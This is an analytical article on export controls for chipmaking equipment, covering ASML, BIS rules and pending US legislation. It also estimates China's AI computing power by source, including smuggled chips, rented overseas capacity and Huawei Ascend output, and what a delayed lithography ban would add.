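China adopted decrees in 2026 that threaten heavy penalties for foreign companies that break contracts to comply with foreign sanctions, according to IO+. If ASML obeyed an American order to stop servicing a Chinese fab, it might therefore break Chinese law.

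### Revenue, older chips and abandoned machines

ASML expects China to provide about 20 percent of its sales in 2026, down from 29.1 percent in 2025. *ASML Aktie*, on the German investor site aktiencheck.de, calculates that this is about €9 billion, based on forecast total revenue of €44 billion to €45 billion. IO+ puts ASML's income from servicing in China at only $1 billion to $1.5 billion, so a softer rule on servicing protects a small part of its China sales.

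ASML may be able to sell many of the machines elsewhere. In October it warned that its planned output would not meet demand in 2027 or 2028, according to HotNews.ro's *Mutarea pregătită de SUA privind cea mai valoroasă companie din Europa*, and aktiencheck.de suggests that other customers could take Chinese fabs' places in the queue. That would reduce the loss but might not eliminate it, because the shortage comes from investment in AI, which depends above all on EUV machines, and ASML can't simply switch the factory capacity it uses for immersion machines to EUV.

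The Hindustan Times argues that sales in China also pay for the research that keeps Western toolmakers ahead. This worry seems more serious for Applied Materials and Tokyo Electron than for ASML, because those two companies earn a larger share of their revenue in China and compete there with Chinese makers of etching and deposition tools that are already gaining customers.

A stronger objection is that the act could limit the supply of older chips. China, the main producer of 28-nanometre chips, could not expand that production without new DUV machines. Buyers of older memory are also counting on new Chinese supply to bring down soaring prices. Chipmakers elsewhere could build the capacity instead, but that would take years. Existing Chinese fabs could keep running if BIS licensed their maintenance, so the December change matters more for buyers of ordinary chips than for ASML's revenue.

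ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, argued in October that the restrictions would speed up China's development of competing machines. Lithos Graphein, a lithography veteran who writes under a pseudonym, told the Hindustan Times how this could happen. If ASML had to stop servicing its machines, they would probably pass to Shanghai Aishengna, a Chinese lithography company, which could hire ASML's local staff, take the machines apart and study their data.

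A Chinese owner can already dismantle a machine, so the ban would mainly free up the people who know how it works. If BIS licensed servicing, many of them would stay at ASML. But BIS would be most likely to refuse licences for the most advanced fabs, which have the machines a Chinese competitor would most want to copy.

### The president's bargaining room

The White House's known objections are to a House bill on AI chip exports, not the MATCH Act. In January 2026 David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, endorsed a post arguing that the chip bill would handicap the president in positioning the United States against China, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026). The same argument applies to the MATCH Act, because a president who had to restrict machines could not offer to hold off on restrictions in exchange for minerals.

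The committee text and the June version would leave the president some discretion, since BIS can still grant a licence under a presumption of denial. The original House bill and the Senate bill would leave much less, because they set a policy of denial. A deadline in law could also help American negotiators, who could tell the Dutch and Japanese governments that the administration had no power to wait.

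### Whether a legal deadline would end the delays

Even with the waiver, the committee text would require a decision on the allies within about ten months. That is slightly faster than the first Dutch controls, which took effect nearly 11 months after the American rule of October 2022, and much faster than those on the NXT:1970i and 1980i, which took 23 months. The House texts would also require American controls to follow if allies failed to agree, whereas sales have continued in such cases since 2022.

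Officials could still cause delay when certifying that allies had complied. They might accept a Dutch system of case-by-case licences as equivalent in practice to an American presumption of denial, and under the June text they could keep that judgement from the public.

A bigger gap in the schedule is that none of the four texts sets a deadline for writing the rules on allied machines, only for the decision that triggers them. BIS could act quickly, because the House texts preserve its exemption from the usual public consultation. But they also preserve its protection from most lawsuits over its decisions, so a toolmaker or an advocacy group would find it hard to make the agency issue a late rule. Congress could still complain, hold hearings or withhold money.

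Under the committee text, the waiver postpones only the decision on allies, so American companies would face their new restrictions on day 240 while ASML and Tokyo Electron could keep selling for at least another 60 days. However, under another clause, nothing in the bill directs officials to impose "unilateral controls" where allied controls do not have the same practical effect. The clause is probably meant to protect American toolmakers from restrictions that their competitors escape, but BIS could also cite it as a reason to delay the American rules until the allied ones were ready.

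My best guess is that a law like the House version would shorten the gap between American and allied controls but let BIS decide its exact length, and that a law like the Senate version would leave the administration free to prolong the gap.

Chinese fabs would meanwhile know roughly when sales were due to end. The committee text requires officials to take steps against stockpiling if they use the waiver, but it does not require any during the first 240 days. At the 2026 rate, ASML would earn about €6 billion in China over those 240 days, including revenue from servicing and from machines the bill does not cover. Chinese fabs would want to buy faster than that, but ASML already can't make enough machines to meet demand, so they might not find enough for sale.

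## How much AI computing power China has, and where it comes from

Chinese fabs are only one of five sources of computing power for the country's AI developers, who also use American chips bought legally, processors that foreign fabs made for Chinese designers, smuggled chips, and capacity rented in data centres abroad. No government publishes a count of all five. Private estimates of the total in 2026 range from 2.8 million to about 6 million Nvidia H100 equivalents.

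Most researchers measure AI computing power in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power, divides the number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second by the H100's 1,979 trillion. Huawei's newest AI chip, the Ascend 950, performs about 1,000 trillion, so it counts as about half an H100. The unit ignores memory and software, which can matter a great deal. Nvidia's H20 counts as 0.15 of an H100, but it moves data in and out of memory so quickly that ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* describes it as arguably better than the H100 for answering users' queries.

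### Estimates of the total

In April 2026, ChinaTalk added up chips from each source and estimated China's AI computing power at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent confidence range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million. A second ChinaTalk analyst, working separately, estimated how much computing power Chinese companies' models need for training and daily use, and got nearly the same number. Both estimates are so uncertain that the match could be luck.

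| Source | H100-equivalents, April 2026 | Range | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips of Chinese design | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million | 32% |
| Legal purchases from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | 16% |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million | 16% |
| Capacity rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million | 36% |

In October 2026 the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, estimated China's total AI computing power at 4.6 million H100-equivalents and forecast 8.8 million for 2027, according to the Russian site ServerNews, which cited the *South China Morning Post*. In November, ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* used a model to estimate that rented capacity was roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents, or about a fifth of China's supply, which implies a total of about 6 million.

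Growth explains some of the gap between 2.8 million and 4.6 million, but probably not all of it. Epoch expects Huawei to produce about 880,000 H100-equivalents in all of 2026, and the main Southeast Asian sites with likely Chinese tenants added about 700,000 between January and October. Together these come to less than the 1.8 million increase that supposedly happened in half a year. The newest separate estimates for each source add up to about 4 million, excluding any chips smuggled in 2026 or made that year by Huawei's Chinese rivals. That is closer to IFP's total than to either of ChinaTalk's.

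### Legal purchases

ChinaTalk is most confident in its figure for legal purchases, because the sellers are public companies whose filings show much of what they sold to China. Before October 2022, Chinese buyers could import Nvidia's A100 freely, and they probably bought about 198,000. In the following year they bought about 237,000 A800s and H800s, which Nvidia had designed to fall just outside the first controls. They then bought about 1.5 million H20s, but these add only 224,000 H100-equivalents, less than twice the computing power of 116,000 H800s.

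Two reports seem to conflict because one counts chips and the other measures computing power. Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* reports that Nvidia shipped 2.2 million AI chips to China in 2025 and Huawei shipped 812,000. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* found that Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as the leading source of computing power in China, at least on paper. If all the Nvidia chips were H20s, they would equal about 330,000 H100s in computing power, compared with roughly 500,000 for Huawei's chips. But ChinaTalk counts only 1.5 million H20s over the whole period Nvidia sold them, so the 2.2 million probably includes other models, and perhaps smuggled chips.

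Licensed supply has almost stopped since then, even though BIS began considering sales of the H200, a much more powerful chip, in January 2026. American officials said in July that the number of Nvidia processors shipped since had been "trivial", according to The Business Times' *Chinese AI chipmakers poised to gain from Beijing’s tech push*. Chinese policy is part of the reason. American regulators required Chinese buyers to use their H200s inside China, while the Chinese government told technology companies to keep Nvidia hardware for their operations abroad, according to a May Tom's Hardware article reposted by SoylentNews. Many H200s are said to be in Hong Kong, and Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard* suggests that Beijing could let small numbers in if the shortage worsens.

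The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculated that three million H200 chips would give China more computing power than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. A change of policy in Beijing could therefore alter China's total computing power faster than any new fab.

### Smuggled chips

The most detailed estimate of smuggling, Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (April 2026), has a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch estimated the flow of smuggled chips at both ends to reach this figure.

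At the export end, Epoch collected indictments and press investigations about chips that went missing or left their declared route. These allegations add up to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, most from two cases, one involving employees of the server maker Supermicro and the other the Singapore company Megaspeed. Epoch discounted this total somewhat because many of the claims have yet to be tested in court and some of the chips may never have reached China. It then scaled the result up to account for undetected smuggling, assuming that investigators and journalists had found about a quarter of the total but allowing for anything from 10 to 80 percent. This method gave a median estimate of 530,000 H100-equivalents.

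For its estimate from the Chinese side, Epoch multiplied the number of dealers in banned chips by the number each probably sold, then added an allowance for buyers who arranged their own imports. The result was 700,000 chips. The two estimates are close, but both depend on guesses about activity nobody has observed, so the true figure could easily be half or double.

ChinaTalk's lower figure of 452,000 comes mostly from different assumptions about which chips were smuggled. Its estimate of the number of chips, 378,000, is fairly close to Epoch's 466,000, but Epoch assumed that about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, each with roughly the computing power of two and a half H100s. Trade records provide some independent evidence of large-scale smuggling. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia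 in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

IFP's figures for smuggling are harder to interpret. Hindustan Times reports IFP's estimate that smuggled chips provide a fifth of China's current supply. Its article *China plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia whiplash* gives IFP's forecast for the end of 2027 as 7 percent. A fifth of 4.6 million is about 920,000, but 7 percent of 8.8 million is about 620,000. Smuggled chips rarely leave the country and few would wear out within a year or so, so the two percentages probably don't measure the same thing. The smaller one might cover only the newest chips.

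### Capacity rented overseas

Cloud companies do not publish how much capacity they rent to Chinese customers, according to *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, so researchers have to infer it from the sites themselves.

For its April estimate, ChinaTalk listed known projects, assigned each a plausible range of chips, applied a multiplier to account for projects it had missed, and ran a simulation. The biggest uncertainty was a single ByteDance and Oracle cluster in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore. By November, ChinaTalk had cut the rented share of China's computing power from more than a third to about a fifth, even though its estimate of the rented amount had risen slightly, from 1.0 million to 1.2 million H100-equivalents. The share fell mainly because the new model includes much more computing power from other sources. The April amount may have been too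 high for its date. If tracked sites added 700,000 H100-equivalents between January and October, Chinese tenants can't have had much more than half a million at the start of the year, unless they also rented a lot of untracked capacity.

Rented capacity matters more for the largest models than its share of the total suggests. ChinaTalk estimates that a third of the capacity in clusters of more than 2,000 chips, the size needed to train an advanced model, is rented. The distance to rented data centres should not prevent Chinese companies from using them for large-scale training, because the chips in a training run mostly communicate with one another inside the data centre. ChinaTalk argued in April that communication delays would prevent it, but has since dropped that argument. It now cites an analysis by Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, which found signs of Blackwell chips in six leading models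 from four Chinese developers. China's developers can obtain Blackwells only by renting or smuggling them.

IFP expected rented capacity to grow from 1 million H100-equivalents in 2026 to 2.8 million by the end of 2027, nearly a third of the forecast total. It made that forecast before BIS issued the remote access rule in November, so the forecast is now best read as an estimate of what Chinese companies might have had without the rule. Oracle had already cancelled a reported lease of 100,000 chips to Tencent in early November. ByteDance and Alibaba had applied for 1.12 million H200s for their own data centres in Southeast Asia, about as much computing power as everything Chinese companies were renting. BIS returned the applications without a decision.

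IFP's forecast may have been too high. IFP expected about 65 percent of China's computing power in 2027, or 5.7 million H100-equivalents, to come from American-designed chips. Subtracting 2.8 million for rental and 0.6 to 0.9 million for smuggling leaves at least 2 million for legal purchases, more than four times what ChinaTalk counted in April. That would require very large imports of H200s or similar chips, and hardly any have arrived.

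### Huawei's output and the dies from Taiwan

Huawei accounts for about 700,000 of the 904,000 H100-equivalents that ChinaTalk attributed to Chinese designers. Alibaba's chip unit, T-Head, is second with about 70,000. Epoch estimates that Huawei made 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026. Epoch based its 2026 estimate on the memory available for each model, and the figure matches Huawei's own expectations, as reported by the *Wall Street Journal*.

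| Ascend model | Units in 2026 | Source of memory | Approximate H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory than HBM, probably from CXMT | 380,000 |
| 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, mostly stockpiled before the 2024 control took effect | 340,000 |
| 950DT | 240,000 | HBM from the Chinese makers CXMT and XMC | 120,000 |
| 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM | 40,000 |

On these figures, only about 14 percent of the year's computing power comes from chips with Chinese HBM, and more than 40 percent still depends on foreign HBM. Epoch calls its estimate of smuggled memory highly speculative because it relies on unexplained jumps in the revenue of two Samsung distributors.

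Many of the processors inside these packages were not Chinese-made either. Huawei obtained about $500 million worth of 7-nanometre wafers from TSMC through Sophgo, and a teardown of the 910C, its leading chip in 2025, found dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. In 2024 Patel and colleagues judged the TSMC supply small compared with Huawei's domestic production. The teardown suggests that it mattered more than they thought, at least in that year. Epoch and ChinaTalk count the finished chips as Huawei's and give no separate total for the TSMC dies, so estimates of "domestic" output through 2025 overstate what Chinese fabs could make.

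Other Chinese designers used TSMC and Samsung legally. Under a due-diligence provision, foundries and packaging companies could themselves certify that an advanced chip was not a restricted AI processor and ship it without a licence. BIS removed that option in November 2026 as part of the remote access rule. TSMC and Samsung have since paused some shipments to ByteDance, Baidu and the phone maker Xiaomi, according to a *Financial Times* report that ChinaTalk cites. ChinaTalk expects BIS to approve most phone chips eventually. It did not try to estimate how much AI computing power China had gained through the provision.

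### SMIC's wafers and yields

Huawei depends much more heavily on SMIC for the Ascend 950. The article that SoylentNews reposted says China aims to raise 7- and 5-nanometre production fivefold within two years, to 100,000 wafers a month, which implies a starting point of about 20,000. It puts capacity for all chips of 22 nanometres and below at 30,000 to 50,000 wafers a month in 2025 and 50,000 to 60,000 or more in 2026. JP Morgan estimates that an Ascend processor takes about eight months from blank wafer to finished package, compared with about three months for similar chips at TSMC.

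Estimates of SMIC's yield differ widely. Industry insiders told Hindustan Times that using older lithography machines for advanced chips gives a yield of about 40 percent, compared with the usual 80 percent. In September 2026 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, put the yield of SMIC's 7-nanometre process at 26 percent and TSMC's at 90 percent, according to Heffernan's *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two*.

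Die size could account for the difference. In a simple model, defects fall randomly across the wafer and any one of them ruins a die:

yield = e^(−defect density × die area)

The 910C contains two dies of about 665 square millimetres each, and the 950 has two of about 400. If a 665-square-millimetre die yields 26 percent, the formula gives about 0.2 defects per square centimetre. At the same defect density, a 400-square-millimetre die would yield 44 percent. The two estimates may therefore reflect the same manufacturing quality on different chips, although neither source gives the die size behind its figure. Epoch thinks Huawei probably chose smaller dies for the 950 to improve yield.

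A rough calculation suggests that SMIC has enough wafers for Huawei's current plans. A 300-millimetre wafer has room for about 140 dies of 400 square millimetres. At a yield of 40 percent, 56 work, enough for 28 two-die processors. If a fifth of the processors are lost in packaging, the rate Epoch assumes for an earlier Ascend chip, each wafer produces about 22 finished processors. The 1.07 million Ascend 950s in Epoch's estimate would need about 48,000 wafers, or 4,000 a month. At a yield of 26 percent, they would need about 6,000 a month. Both figures are well below 20,000 a month, though SMIC has to divide its advanced wafers between AI chips for several designers and phone processors.

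SMIC has less room to make each chip more powerful. David Dai of the broker Bernstein says Chinese chipmakers "are not able to shrink any more" with the tools they have, though Epoch expects SMIC's next process to fit in 20 percent more transistors. Epoch expects Huawei to get most of its planned fourfold improvement between the 950 and the 970, due in late 2028, by using larger dies or putting more of them in each package.

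### HBM as the main limit

According to Epoch, the supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) limits Huawei's production in 2026. Chinese companies stockpiled about 13 million stacks of foreign HBM in the last months of 2024, before the US control took effect. Epoch assumes that 80 percent went to Huawei and expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. Huawei would then have only the HBM that Chinese companies can make or smugglers can bring in.

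CXMT has begun making HBM3, a generation that South Korean companies started shipping in 2022, but only a fifth of its output is usable, Hindustan Times reports. Epoch uses a SemiAnalysis projection that CXMT will devote 30,000 wafers a month to HBM by the end of 2026, up from 5,000 a year earlier, and 100,000 by the end of 2028. Even with that growth, Epoch calculates that if Huawei used only Chinese HBM, its output of computing power would stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028.

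Packaging seems to be less of a constraint. Chinese companies have assembled and packaged chips for foreign customers for decades, and Epoch notes that they can still import many of the tools for stacking dies. Packaging failures will become a bigger risk as Huawei puts more dies and memory into each package, because each failure will waste more working chips.

The 950PR complicates this account because it doesn't use HBM, so an HBM shortage can't directly explain why Huawei isn't making more of them. Yet Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, said in September that the company lacked the capacity to meet even Chinese demand, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*. He did not identify the bottleneck, but SMIC's advanced capacity is the obvious candidate. If so, Huawei's share of that capacity must be much smaller than the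 total suggests. Other possibilities are the supply of CXMT's slower memory and the eight-month production time, which prevents Huawei from responding quickly to new orders. HBM is clearly the main limit on Huawei's best chips, but the evidence is weaker for its output as a whole.

Epoch expects the main limit on Huawei's AI computing power to shift from memory to processors by 2028. In 2026 Nvidia has about 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as Huawei could get from Chinese suppliers, and its chips deliver 2.7 times as much computing power per gigabyte. Epoch expects the memory ratio to fall to 11 by 2028 and the ratio of computing power per gigabyte to rise to 9. Huawei would then have far more memory than in 2026, but its processors would still be much weaker than Nvidia's, and it cannot easily improve them without better lithography machines.

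### Horinger, Colossus 2 and the national comparison

Epoch estimates that Nvidia will produce about 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026, so Huawei's 880,000 would be less than 4 percent of that. But Nvidia sells worldwide, so its output does not measure how much computing power American developers have.

Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is one of China's largest AI data centres. According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), updated on 6 November, it has 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 megawatts of power for computing equipment. That is about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

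Epoch used satellite photographs to count and measure the cooling equipment on each building. It estimated how much heat the equipment could remove, and from that how much electricity the chips inside could use. It checked this power estimate against the site's electrical substation and backup generators. It also looked for signs that a building was operating, such as moving fans, water vapour and parked cars. It then used Huawei's sales, allowing for the time between sale and installation, to estimate which chips the buildings held. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* reports an estimate of about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs.

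The site had one building running in June 2025, a second by May 2026 and a third by August, which raised its capacity from 19,000 H100-equivalents to 81,000. Epoch expects a fourth to raise the total to 104,000 around the end of 2026. Electricity evidently does not limit the site. According to SemiAnalysis figures cited in Xataka, Nvidia's newest chips are about 2.5 times as efficient as those at Chinese sites, so a Chinese site would have about 40 percent of the computing power of an American one with the same power supply.

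The 7 percent figure compares only two sites. Horinger has less than 2 percent of the computing power IFP estimates for all of China, and it contains no rented or smuggled American chips. It may not be China's largest site for long. Global Times' *China’s intelligent computing power projected to soar 87.9% in 2026* describes a campus in Ulanqab, also in Inner Mongolia, as the country's biggest AI computing park, with 2 gigawatts planned. Planned power is a poor guide to how many chips are installed, though. A Chinese official, Liu Wenqiang, says the country has 52 AI computing centres with more than 10,000 chips each, according to Pogled.info's *Китай ще увеличи изчислителните си мощности за ИИ до 10 000 екзафлопса*. The two-site comparison is more useful for training, where a developer may need tens of thousands of chips in one place, than for serving users, which many smaller sites can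 share.

National comparisons show a large American lead but disagree about its size. Using customs records and estimates of domestic production, Epoch found that 72 percent of the AI computing power added worldwide since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, a ratio of roughly 7 to 1. IFP puts the American advantage in computing power for training at about 16 to 1. Epoch counts all the chips in each country, whatever their use, while IFP counts only training. IFP's ratio may be higher because American companies devote a larger share of their chips to training or have more of them in large clusters. Neither ratio is a good guide to the quality of the models, since 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts the best Chinese models only about six and a half months behind the best American ones.

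Chinese figures are in exaflops, with one exaflop equal to a billion billion operations a second. According to the Global Times article, the research firm IDC and the server maker Inspur project that China will have 2,576.5 exaflops of computing power in 2026. That equals about 2.6 million H100s if the figure refers to 16-bit operations, or 1.3 million if it refers to 8-bit ones. The higher number is plausible for chips inside China, since IFP's total without rented capacity is about 3.6 million.

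### Training models and serving users

Chinese-made chips have so far been more useful for running AI models than for training the best ones. In a large training run, thousands of chips work on the same model and constantly exchange results, so slow connections or a software fault can leave many of them idle. A company serving users can divide their queries among smaller groups of chips.

Serving a model has two stages, and Huawei has designed a version of the Ascend 950 for each. In the first, prefill, the chip processes the user's prompt, which requires a lot of arithmetic but moves relatively little data. The 950PR is for this stage and uses slower memory, which moves 1.6 terabytes a second. In the second, decode, the chip generates the answer piece by piece and has to reread much of the model's stored data for each piece. Huawei reserves its scarce HBM for the decode version, the 950DT,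 which can move 4 terabytes a second.

DeepSeek said in December 2026 that Ascend 950s were handling substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*. This is good evidence that the chips work reliably with real users, but it does not show how much of DeepSeek's traffic they carry or whether they could have trained the model.

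Chinese companies have had mixed results training models on domestic chips. DeepSeek tried to train an earlier model, R2, on Huawei's Ascend chips, but could not complete a run even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia, according to Epoch. It is now training its next flagship, V5, on Ascends, people familiar with the matter told the *Wall Street Journal*, in an article the Hindustan Times republished as *China’s AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips*. They said success would show that Chinese chips can handle large-scale training of the most advanced models. The delivery company Meituan says it has already trained a model with a trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model, on 50,000 domestic chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* leaves open whether that claim is technically plausible.

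Huawei tries to make up for weaker chips by connecting more of them. Its current system links 384 Ascend chips at full speed, compared with 72 chips in an Nvidia rack, and it plans to ship one with 8,192 in late 2026. In the larger system, distant chips have to share connections, so performance will depend on how well the software keeps related work on nearby chips. Huawei has not published the measurements that would show how well this works.

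Most leading Chinese developers still use Nvidia chips for their flagship models, especially in pretraining, the long first stage that gives a model its basic abilities. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects limits on rented computing capacity to have a major effect on pretraining, according to Lin's *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*. A person familiar with Moonshot's operations told Reuters that the time between the Chinese developer's major releases could grow from about six months to more than a year if it lost all its overseas capacity.

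Even developers with access to Ascend chips have to choose between training models and serving users. Since mid-November, DeepSeek has limited the length of documents its chatbot accepts in order to shift computing power to training.

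## What a delayed rule adds to Chinese computing power

A delay in an equipment rule lets Chinese fabs get extra machines, but AI developers gain nothing until those machines have produced processors. The gain can be estimated by tracing what the extra machines produce. The example used here is a six-month delay in stopping exports of immersion DUV machines, the type China is furthest from replacing.

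Whether a delay gives China more lithography machines depends on the kind of delay. ASML needs no American licence to ship these machines from the Netherlands, so China gets no extra machines if BIS is late with a rule that exempts Dutch exporters, as the December 2024 rule did. China does get extra machines for as long as the Dutch government keeps approving exports that a stricter rule would have stopped.

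### From machines to wafers

The Center for Technology and Statecraft (CTS), a new Washington think tank, wants a complete ban on these exports. In September 2026 it estimated that Chinese-owned fabs had imported 343 of ASML's immersion machines between 2012 and March 2026, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *美智库指中国加速囤积光刻机 吁全面禁售浸没式DUV设备*. About 90 arrived in 2024 and 89 in 2025, all of them NXT:1980i models. The CTS total does not subtract machines that fabs have since retired or re-exported. The Hindustan Times figure of at least 340 machines probably comes from this estimate.

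Tom's Hardware's *China stockpiled 343 immersion DUV tools for advanced chipmaking* points out that nobody can use ASML's accounts to verify the annual numbers. They are at least possible, since ASML sold 129 immersion machines worldwide in 2024 and 131 in 2025. The House Select Committee on the CCP, which had sales records from the toolmakers, also found that China took the majority of ASML's immersion machines in 2024.

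At that pace, a six-month delay lets in 45 machines. Deliveries may have slowed since then. China's share of ASML's system sales fell from 33 percent in 2025 to 19 percent in the first quarter of 2026 and 14 percent in the second. If deliveries of immersion machines halved too, a six-month delay would let in about 22. But China's share also falls when ASML sells more EUV machines elsewhere, so deliveries to China may have dropped by less. A low case of 20 machines is therefore a cautious assumption.

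The NXT:1980Di, one version of this model, exposes 275 wafers an hour (de Graaf, Weichselbaum and colleagues, *NXT:1980Di immersion scanner for 7nm and 5nm production nodes*, 2016). The American Enterprise Institute (AEI), another Washington think tank, gives a range of 275 to 330 for the newer version. *The Lithography Loophole* (AEI, 2026) calculates that a machine running without a pause could make 2.4 million exposures a year. ASML advertises uptime above 97 percent (*TWINSCAN NXT:1980Di*), but a working machine may still be waiting for wafers or exposing test wafers. If it does useful work 60 percent of the time at the lower speed, or 75 percent at the higher one, it makes about 120,000 to 180,000 exposures a month.

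Each advanced wafer needs many of those exposures. ASML counted 34 lithography steps for a 7-nanometre chip made with immersion machines and multiple patterning, compared with 9 with EUV, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *7nm lithography choices*. The count dates from before EUV was ready for mass production.

SMIC may need more exposures per wafer. A contributor to the SemiWiki forum, working from images of an opened chip, concluded that SMIC's two lowest wiring layers take four exposures each. AEI thinks that about a dozen critical layers need double or quadruple patterning, and four exposures for each would make 48. A low case of 50 exposures per wafer allows for this. AEI counts more than 80 lithography steps in total, but a fab can print the coarser layers on dry machines. If it used immersion machines for every step, its output would be more than a third below the low case.

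One machine can therefore support between 2,400 and 5,300 advanced wafers a month.

### From wafers to computing power

Each Huawei Ascend 950 processor uses two dies, and a wafer has room for about 140 of them. Industry insiders put the yield from SMIC's methods at about 40 percent. TechInsights, a firm that takes chips apart for analysis, expects in *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) that SMIC's newest process will give low yields on large data-centre chips, even though it works for phones. AEI cites yields as low as 20 percent for SMIC's 5-nanometre process, so 20 percent is the low case.

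| Step | Low | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines delivered in six months | 20 | 45 | Low: assumption; high: CTS |
| Exposures per machine per month | 120,000 | 180,000 | Rated speed, with assumed use of 60% and 75% |
| Immersion exposures per wafer | 50 | 34 | Low: assumption based on AEI; high: ASML |
| Added wafers per month | 48,000 | 238,000 | First row × second ÷ third |
| Yield | 20% | 40% | Low: AEI; high: industry insiders |
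| Finished processors per wafer | 11 | 22 | 140 dies, two per processor, a fifth lost in packaging |
| TPP per processor | 8,000 | 8,000 | Ascend 950: 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second |
| Added H100-equivalents per year | 3.3 million | 32 million | H100 has a TPP of about 15,800 |

The high estimate is more than Nvidia's entire output for 2026. It is an upper limit that China would reach only if every new machine were used only to make AI processors and the fabs had all the other equipment, memory and packaging they needed.

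China's existing machines produce far fewer wafers than this ceiling would suggest. About 300 of them are good enough for 7-nanometre work, and by the same arithmetic they could support at least 720,000 advanced wafers a month. Actual production is about 20,000. UBS estimates that China makes only 30,000 to 50,000 wafers a month at 28/22 nanometres and below, according to Tom's Hardware. Most of the machines must be making memory or older chips, or standing idle.

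CTS estimates that one NXT:1980i, in a fab with enough other equipment, might support more than 100,000 Ascend 910Cs a year. That is lower than the 180,000 to 810,000 given by the formula in the table, after allowing for the 910C's larger dies. A fab that needs more exposures per wafer, or keeps its machines less busy, would come closer to CTS's estimate. At 100,000 each, 45 machines would still support 4.5 million 910Cs a year, three times as many AI chips as Huawei expected to ship in 2026.

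A more realistic estimate uses the fleet's current output, which avoids the uncertain figures for speed and exposures. Fabs now make 20,000 advanced wafers a month with 300 machines, or about 67 per machine. If they divide new machines among products as they have divided the old ones, 20 more machines would add about 1,300 advanced wafers a month, and 45 would add about 3,000. If all those wafers went to AI processors, they would yield 90,000 to 410,000 H100-equivalents a year. Huawei's AI chips need only about a quarter of SMIC's advanced wafers today, and at that share the gain would be 23,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents a year.

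New machines may do more for AI than the average old one, because China wants to raise advanced production to 100,000 wafers a month. But it could probably reach that target with machines it already has. That output would occupy about 20 to 40 immersion machines by the formula, or roughly 80 to 150 by CTS's figure, and China could take either number from older production. Further imports would still help, though much less than the ceiling suggests, by letting China make more AI processors without giving up car chips or memory.

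### When extra machines add nothing

Each AI processor needs dies, memory and packaging, so output is limited by whichever is in shortest supply. Suppose China can make enough dies for 100,000 processors a month, enough memory for 40,000 and enough packaging for 60,000. It will produce 40,000 processors a month. Another 20 lithography machines would increase the supply of dies but not the number of finished processors.

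China may have been in roughly this position since 2025. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, September 2025) identified high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as the bottleneck. According to The Decoder's summary of the findings, Huawei had stockpiled more than 2.9 million Ascend dies made by TSMC, and SMIC was no longer the chief constraint. Epoch AI also identifies HBM as the main limit for 2026. If that is right, the machines that arrived in 2025 have so far added little or nothing to the number of Huawei's best chips.

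But immersion machines can also help with memory. CXMT has no EUV machines, so it makes its newer DRAM with immersion lithography and multiple patterning, and Tom's Hardware describes its growth as limited by lithography. An imported machine could therefore go to the memory industry, where capacity is short. It would not add much HBM at present, because CXMT was on course for about 350,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026 and was expected to use only 30,000 of them for HBM. CXMT has good reason to sell the rest as ordinary memory, since contract prices for DRAM nearly doubled in the first quarter of 2026.

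Extra machines also add no computing power while they make older chips, but fabs may not keep them on that work permanently. Dean Ball (2025), of the Foundation for American Innovation, testified to the House that fabs in China either stockpile machines bought for older production or divert them to advanced lines. CTS also warns of diversion, according to Lianhe Zaobao. But neither Ball nor CTS shows how many machines fabs have diverted. The Dutch government also does not publish its criteria for deciding which Chinese fabs may receive machines.

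Chip output is limited by the scarcest input, so the delay that has demonstrably mattered is the one in restricting high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Most of the 430,000 Ascend 910Cs in Epoch's estimate for 2026 depend on HBM that Chinese companies stockpiled in the months before the US control of December 2024. Those few months of imports have contributed more to China's current AI output than much longer access to lithography machines it did not yet need.

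### From delivery to finished chips

After engineers install and calibrate a new lithography machine, the fab runs test wafers until the machine prints each layer as accurately as those already on the line. SMIC began testing a Chinese-made immersion machine in September 2025 and aimed to bring it into production from 2027, according to Tom's Hardware. That is at least 15 months for an unproven design. Six months is a reasonable assumption for an ASML model that SMIC has used for years, though no published measurement supports it.

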